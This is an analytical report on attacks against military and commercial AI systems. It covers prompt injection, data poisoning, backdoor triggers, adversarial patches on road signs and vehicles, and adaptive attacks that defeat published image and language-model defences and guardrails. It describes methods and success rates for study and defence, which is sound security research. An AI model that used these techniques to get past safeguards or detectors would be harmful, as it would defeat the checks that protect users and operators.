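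When GenAI.mil launched, experts warned that prompt injection could enable espionage if an intruder compromised a user's account or computer, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform*. Marine Corps Times quotes Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyber unit, who compared a successful injection to an enemy turning somebody on the inside. The security company he co-founded had found such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), written for American state and local governments, reports that attackers are already testing the method to steal information and gain access to systems. None of these sources describes a successful attack on GenAI.mil.

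The military also benefits from using a popular commercial model, because researchers around the world look for flaws in it and the provider can fix them for all its customers. But the fixes may reach the military late. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) on 9 February that its model was being added to the platform, more than six months before the department's announcement. Even then, DefenseScoop reports, users got GPT-5.4 Terra, with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra to follow soon. During such a delay, an attacker may be able to use flaws that the provider has already fixed in the public version and perhaps described.

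In early 2026, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems, but the label is not evidence that anyone had tampered with a model. According to DefenseScoop, the two sides were in dispute because Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge ruled the department's actions "illegal and baseless".

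### Chinese and Russian writing on attacking AI

Chinese military writers openly discuss attacks on an enemy's AI. In May 2020, a column in PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described breaking into and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems as normal in war. It added that algorithms based on big data remained vulnerable to poisoned data. The column was mainly a warning about the risks of using AI, so it presumably applied to China's own systems too.

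By 2025 the idea had a name, "counter-AI warfare". Defense One summarises a PLA Daily article from May of that year that divides the enemy's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. Troops can attack the data by planting false examples or changing how a vehicle appears to radar, heat sensors and cameras. They can attack the algorithms with inputs designed to exploit their weak points. They can attack computing power by bombing data centres or flooding the battlefield with signals that take time to process. The article recommends attacking all three at once.

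Attacking the third target has little to do with machine learning, since bombs and jamming work against any computer. Much of the plan for the first target is traditional deception, adapted to fool AI systems. The plan is therefore broader than the attacks most researchers study, and a defence that only made the model more robust would not address much of it.

Defense One also describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground, in which one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The other side, which used AI to help select targets, fired at the decoys and gave away its own positions. More than half of its firing units were counted as destroyed. The exercise shows that Chinese troops have practised against opponents who use AI. It doesn't prove that the AI was the weak point, because the account comes from the winning commander and human analysts might have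 fallen for the same decoys.

Russian writing is less specific. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compared articles in Russian and Chinese military publications from 2014 to October 2024. Russian authors hope that AI will be a cheap way to offset an opponent's strengths and exploit his weaknesses, and they expect their own future robots to resist manipulation. The seven main assumptions the study identifies in Russian writing do not include attacks on enemy AI, although some Russian authors have discussed steering an enemy's decisions through the information his automated command systems process. In the Chinese material, by contrast, the study found a view of war that requires "active manipulation of algorithms, data, and the opponents' minds".

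Writers elsewhere make similar proposals. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, recommends data pollution and deception against Chinese decision-support systems. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* advises Washington to invest in deceiving Chinese sensors. These proposals are good evidence that military thinkers on several sides regard AI as a target, but they don't show that anyone can attack it successfully.

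Neither Defense One nor Puranen and Kukkola report a confirmed wartime attack on a military learning system. Defense One's evidence consists of exercises, studies and products for sale. It cites Ukraine on the growing importance of deception in general, but describes no case of one side deliberately fooling the other's model. Puranen and Kukkola called AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in that war so far, which would mean there have been few systems to attack.

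The lack of public reports of attacks on military AI is weak evidence that none have happened. An army that had found a way to fool an enemy's detector would want to keep it secret so that it could keep using it. The enemy might not notice the attack, because a drone that flies past a truck could also have been jammed, damaged or blinded by smoke. To confirm an attack, investigators would need the images the detector received and the scores it gave them, and the army that holds those records has little reason to publish them.

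## What physical and field tests of attacks have shown

Since there is no confirmed wartime attack to study, the best public evidence on attacks outside the laboratory comes from researchers who print patterns, put them in front of real cameras and count how often the software fails. Much of this work uses road signs and ordinary cars, which are easier to obtain than military target recognisers. The results vary so widely that an attack can work every time on one product and never on another.

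### From a printed pattern to a decision

A physical attack has to get through several more steps than a digital attack, which succeeds once the model gives a wrong output. For example, an army might print a pattern on a tarpaulin and spread it over a truck, hoping that the detector on an enemy drone will miss the truck.

| Step | What happens | How the attack can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | A printer turns the calculated colours into ink | The printer can't make some of the colours, or mud and sunlight change them |
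| Camera | The drone films the truck | Distance, angle, glare or motion blur removes the detail |
| Detector | The model looks for vehicles in each frame | The pattern fooled the attacker's practice model but not this one, or works only in some frames |
| Tracker | Software links detections from successive frames into one object | The tracker remembers the truck from an earlier frame |
| Decision | Software or a person weighs the evidence | A heat sensor or an analyst finds the truck anyway |

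Attackers can prepare for the first two steps by testing the pattern at many random sizes, angles and brightness levels as they calculate it, and keeping changes that work in most cases. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used such a method to make altered speed-limit signs. The paper claims that the signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, and that this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

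The tracker is harder to hide from because the attack has to keep working. If the pattern hides the truck in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance that it does so in all of 20 frames is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A tracker that retains a single detection will therefore usually find the truck. Retaining detections also makes decoys more effective. If the detector misclassifies a decoy as a truck in only 10% of frames, the chance of at least one false detection in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Successive frames of a real video look alike, so the true figures would be less extreme, but hiding a truck would still be harder than passing off a decoy as one.

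A second sensor creates a separate problem for the attacker. A pattern designed for a camera may have no effect on a heat sensor or on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, because ink that changes a truck's colours does little to its heat or shape.

### Stickers on road signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran what they describe as the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial cars. Many cars have a camera that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. The researchers put patterned stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Without access to the cars' software, they designed the stickers on publicly available AI models, hoping the attacks would also work on the cars. They chose methods that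 had already transferred from one AI model to another in other researchers' physical tests.

Researchers tested sticker attacks in 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and model used to develop the attack. The stickers had no effect in 28 of them. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Poor reproduction of the attacks can't explain why they mostly failed on commercial products. Before testing the cars, Wang and colleagues repeated three of the attacks under the original conditions, on the kind of model their inventors had used. They got success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

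The likely reason is the cars' memory. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object in memory for no more than three seconds, but these cars appeared to keep a sign and its location in memory until they had driven past it. Because one clear view of the sign was enough, a sticker had to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks with a measure that accounts for this memory. Some published rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even where the attacker had the model's weights. The researchers inferred the memory from how the cars behaved, and call it only one potential major factor.

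The average of 6.67% comes from two combinations that worked every time and 28 that never did. For one of the two successes, the original paper had reported a rate below 20%. These individual results are more useful to a military reader than the average, which matters more to a vandal who wants to confuse any passing car. An army facing a fleet of drones with the same detector needs only one pattern that works, though it has to find out which one that is.

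Some of the test conditions favored the attackers. A road sign is flat and doesn't move, and cars approach it from a known direction, whereas a drone can pass over a truck from any side. The test was weak in other ways, because it used attacks from earlier papers that had not accounted for the cars' memory, and nobody redesigned them after discovering it. It also covered only four models, though Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023.

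### RAND's study of military targets

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, studied attacks on military AI for the Department of Defense. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. They argued that such attacks require too much knowledge and are hard to deliver, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide.

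Zhang and colleagues based the analysis on an invented scenario. American forces are looking for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar, and receivers that pick up the enemy's signals. AI models search the data from each sensor, another system combines the results, and people check anything that system reports. The enemy wants to keep the asset out of those reports. The researchers assumed that the enemy would have to do this physically, with paint, stickers, reflective surfaces or altered signals, because an enemy who could change the images inside American computers could already do worse damage.

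The researchers first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and attacked it digitally with the fast gradient sign method. The network classified 73% of unaltered images correctly. In the table below, "architecture" means the arrangement of the network's layers.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
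|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| Only the architecture | 15% |
| Only the training data | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so all five attacks were highly effective. Keeping the model secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Heavily blurring the images that the least-informed attacker used to build a practice model weakened the attack by only two points.

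These figures cast some doubt on the claim that attackers need a lot of knowledge. They suggest that secrecy gives little protection once an attack reaches the model, at least for a simple model like this one. RAND's reassurance must therefore depend mostly on the physical obstacles. In the experiment, the attacker could change every pixel, which the researchers consider impractical against a distant sensor. They then flew a drone and used printed patches to examine the practical problems of attacking an airborne camera. They also recommended that the department measure attack rates on the models it uses.

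Zhang and colleagues studied only one of the two kinds of attack the enemy in the scenario might use. They considered hiding but left decoys for later because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Decoys may well be the easier attack. Wang and colleagues proved that, with the kind of memory they found in cars, hiding a sign is at least as hard as making a false one appear, and often much harder. In RAND's scenario, enough false alarms could also keep the human checkers busy until they started to ignore the system. The checkers would also miss anything successfully hidden, because they look only at what the system reports.

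Zhang and colleagues recommended combining sensors as a defence. They were less supportive of keeping spare models in reserve, similar to the "battle reserve" models that the National Academies later suggested. In RAND's version, the owner splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on each, and switches to another model if an enemy steals the first. They judged that this generally does more harm than good unless data are unlimited, because each model learns from less data and is therefore weaker and easier to attack.

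They also thought that fast repair would matter more than a perfect defence, as it did with radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. They estimated that engineers would need days or weeks to develop a fix and hours to install the new software. Discovering the attack could take any length of time, because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical warnings.

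Later work also suggests that physical patterns may not be the main worry. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that attacks described in academic papers may fail in real situations, and that an intruder who already has access to a system can often attack its AI more easily by ordinary hacking. The National Academies also thought ordinary hacking might be the larger risk, but still wanted testers to attack the AI component as well as the surrounding network.

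### DARPA's SABER programme

In 2025, DARPA began a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to test such attacks on military machines outdoors. The programme's premise, according to DARPA's web page *SABER*, is that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks therefore remain largely unknown.

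Whether the premise is true depends on what counts as an attack. Marines beat a military AI system outdoors by walking up to a DARPA detector under a cardboard box, but the detector was a prototype and their method involved no calculation. SABER concerns more sophisticated attacks on machines that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that earlier research left out how an enemy would obtain the model's weights and whether the enemy's pattern would still work in changing light and weather while both the camera and the target move. DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper limit on how well attacks work and wants to know how close an enemy could get to that limit.

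SABER pays for an AI red team that combines contractors with government specialists. Other DARPA and government research projects supply the machines. DARPA planned two exercises:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Camera, heat sensor, GPS, lidar, radar | Camera, possibly a heat sensor |
| What the red team tries to reduce | The vehicle's average speed on the way to a goal | The share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed |
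| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

DARPA has not publicly named the ground vehicle. A prospective bidder assumed it would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA's reply neither confirmed nor corrected this. Vehicles of that type are close to practical use. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware) describes four RACER vehicles that drove themselves and detected simulated enemies at Fort Knox, Kentucky, while a person approved any shot. The article mentions no attempt to fool the vehicles.

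The red team will work with four levels of knowledge, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025): white-box, black-box, gray-box (between the two) and hidden-box, which presumably means that the team can't even query the model. The call for proposals does not promise the team any passwords, planted flaws or weights in advance, so the team may have to break in to learn more.

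The team can attack almost any part of the system that supports the AI. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight points of attack. The team could stage scenes that corrupt future training data, interfere with a sensor or the link from it, or break into the database. It could also alter the model, disrupt the data the model receives in use, query the model to extract secret information, or place a patch or a backdoor trigger in its view. The team may use hacking and electronic warfare if they affect the AI. For example, it may steal the weights to design a better patch, but may not simply take over the steering.

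This is much broader than RAND's scenario. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". A combined attack might succeed where a printed pattern alone would fail, especially against a vehicle with five kinds of sensor. SABER does not cover language models. It aims to find weaknesses, not to develop defences, though the red team will share what it learns with the machines' developers.

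### How SABER measures success

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week. In the first experiment, the red team uses existing tools to set a baseline. In the other three, it uses tools that the contractors have developed or adapted. DARPA scores the team with the formula

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

where ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters. The targets are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

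Suppose a vehicle normally averages 10 km/h and an attack slows it to 6, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the score is 2. The team then finds a quicker and cheaper way to mount the same attack, which lowers T to 0.27 and C to 0.2. The score rises to 2.8 and meets the 40% target, although the vehicle still travels at 6 km/h. With equal weights, an attack that cost nothing, took no time and had no effect would score 3.

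DARPA can prevent such results by giving P most of the weight, and it may change the weights between exercises. Time and cost matter, since an army won't use an attack that takes a month to prepare for each truck. But a published rise in ARTE would not show that attacks had become more damaging. To judge that, readers would need P itself for each level of access.

### Contractors, schedule and results

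At least three companies have SABER contracts. On 1 February 2026, Lockheed Martin was awarded $4.7 million (BidPulsar, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*) and BAE Systems $3.9 million (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is developing physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous machines, and will take part in the field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, which is far more than a university team would spend on testing sticker attacks but little for a state preparing for war.

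DARPA had planned to start SABER in November 2025. If the 24-month schedule began with the February awards instead, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second from March to November 2027. On that schedule, only two of the eight experiments would have taken place by early October 2026. No results appear to be public as of that date, and many may never be, because SABER is classified at the Secret level and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

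### Too little danger or too little effort

Researchers may have overstated the danger, which would explain the weak results on real products. An adversarial pattern has to keep working despite printing, distance, movement, the system's memory and other sensors. Most of the published attacks on road signs did not, even though a sign is an easy object to attack. An army that can hide a truck with a net or a shed has little reason to develop such patterns.

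The other explanation is that nobody has publicly tried hard enough. Wang and colleagues tested existing attacks on cars without having seen the cars' software. A state with a captured drone could test thousands of patterns against it on its own range. The two attacks that worked every time show that physical attacks can succeed, and RAND's digital test shows how badly a model can perform when an attack does.

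The public evidence supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that ready-made patterns rarely work on an unfamiliar product. It shows little about what an attacker who owns a copy of the target could do. Both explanations could be partly right, because a state might be able to develop a pattern that works and still find a net cheaper. Even if printed patterns failed, the detector would not be safe, because the net, the shed and the cardboard box would still work.

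To separate the two explanations, testers would have to vary the attacker's knowledge and budget while keeping the machine and the conditions the same. If patterns still fail outdoors when the red team has the model's weights and plenty of time, the danger was overstated. If attacks succeed far more often with greater access and more money, the earlier attackers lacked the knowledge or money they needed. SABER's four levels of access are well suited to this comparison, provided DARPA reports the results for each level separately.

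The testers would also need a plain tarpaulin for comparison. Suppose a drone misses 10% of uncovered trucks, 45% of trucks under a plain green tarpaulin, and 50% of trucks under a tarpaulin with the calculated pattern. The pattern then accounts for only five points of the 40-point increase, and ordinary camouflage accounts for the rest.

Another useful test would be to try the same pattern on several builds of a detector. If the pattern fails on the next build, an enemy would have to capture a new drone after every update, which would give the defender some protection. If it works on ten builds in a row, the enemy might need to capture only one drone in the whole war.

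Finally, a failed attack means little without enough trials. If an attack fails in all 20 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. A week of driving a vehicle across rough ground is unlikely to provide that many runs, so even if the attack failed every time, a single experiment would not rule out a success rate of one in ten.

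## Why security claims about AI often fail to reproduce

Suppose a company reports that its vehicle detector still finds 80% of trucks when someone attacks it. A second team runs the same attack and also gets 80%, but when it designs its own attack, the detector finds only 5%. The company's measurement was reproducible, but a buyer who concluded from it that the detector was hard to fool would have been wrong. The Defense Innovation Board made separate recommendations on reproducibility and technical security, but a buyer needs both here, because a security claim is of little use unless it also holds against attacks that other people design.

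### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

An ordinary test score can be too high or too low by luck, and testing on more images makes the error smaller. Robust accuracy has a second kind of error that only goes one way. Let A be the set of attacks that the testers tried, and compare two quantities on the same test images:

R(A) = the share of images on which every attack in A fails

R* = the share of images on which every permitted attack fails

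A permitted attack is one within the agreed limits, such as the limit ε on how far each pixel may change. Let A be the set of permitted attacks tried, R(A) the share of images on which all of them fail, and R* the share on which every permitted attack fails. If every permitted attack fails on an image, then every attack in A fails too, so R* ≤ R(A). Adding another attack to A can lower R(A) but never raise it. Testing more images does not close the gap between R(A) and R*.

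The detector's 80% might have come from a filter that rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a few levels before the image reaches the neural network. The company's testers run a standard attack on 1,000 images of trucks. The attack calculates which tiny changes to the pixels would raise the loss, but after rounding, a tiny change usually has no effect. The calculation therefore gives no useful direction, the attack changes pixels almost at random, and the detector still finds 800 trucks. The network behind the filter is as easy to fool as it was without the filter. The second team knows about the filter and accounts for the rounding in its calculation. Under this adaptive attack, with the same limit ε, the detector finds only 50 trucks.

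The usual checks would all have supported the first figure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%, and ten laboratories using the same fixed seed would each find exactly 800 trucks. The 5% is only an upper bound, since a third team might push it lower.

A mathematical proof can set a lower bound on a detector's accuracy under attack. If a defender proves that no permitted change can fool the detector for 30% of images, and the detector is still correct on 55% under the best known attack, the true figure is between the two. The proofs available for images typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), so they give little assurance about a repainted truck.

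### Defences for image models

Real defences have failed in the same way as the invented rounding filter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all presented as secure against white-box attackers. Seven worked mainly by depriving the attack of a useful direction. New attacks that stayed within the limits each defence was designed for defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, and left five of them with an accuracy of 5% or less. The other two of the nine used forms of adversarial training and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

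Athalye and his colleagues also listed warning signs of a false result, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, or a model still getting images right when the attacker may change them without limit. Other researchers then began to use the list as a test that defences had to pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass and still owe its score to gradient obfuscation.

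Testing habits improved, but the results did not improve much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2017 hardly any inventors of defences used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. A third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team still got past all 13 defences it studied, using only well-known techniques. In many cases the inventors had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The team chose the 13 for variety, so they are not a random sample, but it reported on every defence it initially picked.

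A weak test and a strong one sometimes give similar scores. AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, is widely accepted as a standard test, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven image models scored between 2.3 and 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under a simpler attack. These models came from a public leaderboard of robust models, where the standard tests suit the usual kinds of defence. A new kind of defence can still score too high. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add a spare category to the model's possible answers. AutoAttack counts pushing an image into the spare category as a success, even though the defender can handle such images safely.

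### Defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argued that tests of language models had become worse than tests of image models were a decade earlier, with many developers reusing a fixed list of old attacks. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and chose for each the method they thought most likely to beat it. They used automated searches, models trained by trial and error to carry out attacks, and a public contest with more than 500 participants.

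Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the separate detection programs let through 71% of adaptive attacks. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

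Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the test conditions differed. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Another reason for caution is that the record depends heavily on a few people who are unusually good at breaking defences. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr or both worked on each of these three studies.

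Other researchers have found the same pattern, though. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences, including three of the same 12, on a small Qwen model. The ones that scored best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That is well below the 2025 figures, but the attack and the model were different, and the defences again did worse against adaptive attacks than fixed ones. The paper proposes a rival defence, so there was some incentive to show that the existing ones were weak.

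Fixed tests can rank two defences in the wrong order, so an official who relies on them may buy the weaker one. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the defence that did better against fixed attacks on one OpenAI model did worse against an adaptive attacker, which succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 37% against the other defence.

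At least one simple defence has held up so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of keeping a model's secrets against an adaptive attacker, with more than 20,000 attacks in total. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such code is suited to narrow tasks like searching an answer for a known password, and it can't detect subtler failures such as a summary that leaves out a convoy.

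### The same model against stronger attackers

By late 2026, some new models had almost stopped failing the older tests. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models had become safe or the attackers were too weak. The Google DeepMind team created 100 tasks in which a model uses other programs, for example to book a tutoring session. A group of 16 AI agents, which shared notes and had 20 tries each, hid text in one program's reply and tried to make the model do something unrelated, such as record a blood-pressure reading.

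| Model used as attacker | Tries allowed | Attacks failed on Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacks failed on Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 76% of tasks | 100% of tasks |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 34% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 10% | 66% |

The defending model is the same throughout each column. A developer who tested Argon with only the two weaker attackers would have reported a perfect score, and anyone who repeated the test would probably have confirmed it.

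Even the last row may overstate the defender's security. In another comparison, with Argon attacking 3.8 Flash, the agents started with an empty list of known methods. The attacks failed on 35% of tasks when the agents did not add to the list, but on only 5% when they could add what had worked and use it on later tasks. An enemy would also learn from one engagement to the next, so a test that starts each case afresh may make the defender look more secure than it is.

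For the experiment, Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's separate filters. They also chose harmless actions so that they could measure whether a model ignores outside instructions, not whether it recognises danger. The figures therefore don't show how often a Gemini product would do real damage.

An attack can also fail because it is faulty. One team tried the only openly available adaptive attacker it knew of on 80 older test cases, and it succeeded in two. The team's own attacker succeeded in six with a modest number of tries. In *RAISED* (2026), researchers attacked their new defence with another team's adaptive program, which made no progress against most of the models and defences. Because the program itself might have been at fault, they did not count this as evidence of robustness and claimed protection only against fixed attacks.

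*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that defenders face an unfairly high standard. An attack counts as a success if it beats one version of one model under favourable conditions, while people expect a defence to work on many models against every attacker. This is a reasonable complaint about how researchers get credit, but a military buyer can't relax the standard in the same way, because an enemy also needs only one method that works. The buyer should still consider how much effort that method takes. A defence that fails after 150 tries is poor protection for a chatbot, but might be quite good for a target recogniser.

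### An error that repeats perfectly

A badly designed test can give more consistent results than a sound one. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, which are programs that screen requests before a language model sees them. Either the guardrail or the model may refuse a harmful request, but most papers report only the total number of refusals. The researchers counted each one's refusals separately for one guardrail that reads only text.

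When the attacker put the request in an image, the guardrail was responsible for none of the refusals. When the attacker disguised the request, for example as a programming exercise, the guardrail was responsible for 41% to 45% of the refusals. That share rose to 99% when the testers let the guardrail read the original request behind the disguise, which no guardrail in service could do.

The researchers found the same flaw in tests of another defence. Its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3, too few to distinguish from chance, when it could no longer read the undisguised request. The flawed test was also more repeatable, with results within 3 points of each other when the team ran it again months later. The published reference code contains this flaw, so a laboratory that copies the code exactly will reproduce it.

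### How reproducibility helps security

Researchers cannot attack a defence properly without running it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers on image defences that came with code for *AutoAdvExBench*, but they could get only 46 of the defences to work after a few hours' effort on each. Most of the failures had mundane causes, such as outdated software libraries or missing instructions. The other 165 defences may or may not be effective, but few people will take the trouble to find out. Researchers have shown that more than 30 published, peer-reviewed image defences are ineffective, and they could do so largely because the code was available.

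Working code also lets machines do some of the checking. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that people could not automate adaptive attacks. Five years later, the best AI agent broke 21% of the real defences in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a test by Carlini and colleagues, and a combination of agents broke 37% in the conference paper. *Claudini* (2026) argues that an automated search for new attacks should now be the minimum test for any defence. Such searches would make good testing easier, but they would also help an enemy find attacks.

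Reproducibility can also help expose tampering, as when a buyer rebuilds a supplier's model to check it. DARPA uses the term "AI provenance" for a verifiable record of where every part of a system came from. The tools it lists for this include rebuildable training, digital signatures and comparisons of how two versions behave.

A signature works on a file's fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents. Almost any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. The supplier signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the army checks the signature with a matching public key before loading the model onto a drone. If someone has swapped the weights on the way, the check fails. A signed record of each dataset, program and model also helps the army find every system that used a component later found to be bad.

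Comparing versions of a detector can reveal unexplained changes, and tampering is easier to see when builds vary less. Suppose engineers run the old and new detectors on the same 10,000 images and count how often they disagree. With an unstable recipe, two untampered builds disagree on about 300 images, with a standard deviation of 30. If someone alters the new build's answers on another 40 images, the total of 340 looks normal. With a stable recipe, untampered builds might disagree on only 30 images, with a standard deviation of 5. The same tampering then raises the total to 70, which is eight standard deviations above the average, and engineers can check what those images have in common.

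None of these tools can find a backdoor that was in the data from the beginning, because a faithful rebuild reproduces the backdoor. The signatures will be valid, since the file is exactly what the supplier approved, and the old and new versions will match. DARPA accepts that probably nobody can guarantee the integrity of internet-scale data, and wants research on limiting how much any suspect part of the data can influence a model.

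### Openness helps attackers too

The code and data that let a second team check a defence also let an enemy build a substitute model and practise attacks on it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for systems that look up documents before answering. The detectors in its first layer were published in full, with their exact thresholds, and an attacker who had read the specification could defeat them.

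Published attacks are also useful to attackers. In the *Claudini* experiments, an AI agent looked for better ways to attack language models, and researchers scored its attacks, with lower scores meaning stronger attacks. The agent reached 2.12 when it started with one known method and internet access, and 0.12 when it had a library of 33 methods and their results. The methods it developed on unrelated models also worked on a model trained to resist attack.

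Secrecy, however, gives limited protection. One of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* depended on a hidden check. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the check and 95% of the time when they knew everything about it. In RAND's digital experiment, hiding a model also had only a modest benefit. A military that expects to lose drones should assume, as cryptographers long have, that the enemy knows how its systems work.

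Secrecy about attacks also makes security claims harder to reproduce. Developers of adaptive attack programs usually keep them private for fear of misuse, and Kurakin's team found that almost none could be rerun when a new model came out. As a result, scores from last year's attacker can't be compared with scores from this year's.

A defence department could manage the conflict through controlled access. A government laboratory would keep the model, the defence and the working attacks, and independent teams with security clearance could use all three. The laboratory could publish what the attackers knew, how many tries they had and how often they succeeded, but not the attacks themselves. When a new version arrived, the laboratory could rerun the old attacks and then pay people to adapt them. But few people would take part. Nasr's contest had more than 500 participants, and a cleared team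 of ten will probably miss some attacks that a group that size would find, so the team's robust accuracy figures will be looser upper bounds.

### Identical copies fail together

A fleet of drones with identical models is easy to test and maintain, but a pattern that fools one drone should fool them all in the same conditions. Suppose a pattern has a 10% chance of working on any particular build of a detector. If 100 drones carry the same build, the pattern has a 10% chance of blinding the whole fleet. If the army instead trains ten builds that fail independently and puts each on ten drones, the expected number of blinded drones is still ten. The chance that all 100 are blinded falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least some are blinded rises from 10% to 65%.

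Many commanders would accept that trade, but the builds would not fail independently, because attacks often carry over from one model to another. Tramèr and his colleagues defeated a defence that relied on a deliberately diverse group of models, and Nasr's team got past several detectors used together. An army that wants variety has to measure it by trying the same attacks on every build and counting how often the builds fail together.

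Engineers can keep the ten builds different and still reproducible by recording the seed and settings for each, so that they can rebuild any of them exactly. They still have to test all ten, and operators have to handle ten slightly different sets of errors.

### Defences that use chance

Some defences add random noise to each image, so the same image can get a different answer each time. A single test result then depends partly on luck, and a second laboratory may not reproduce it. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that such defences should mostly do without the randomness.

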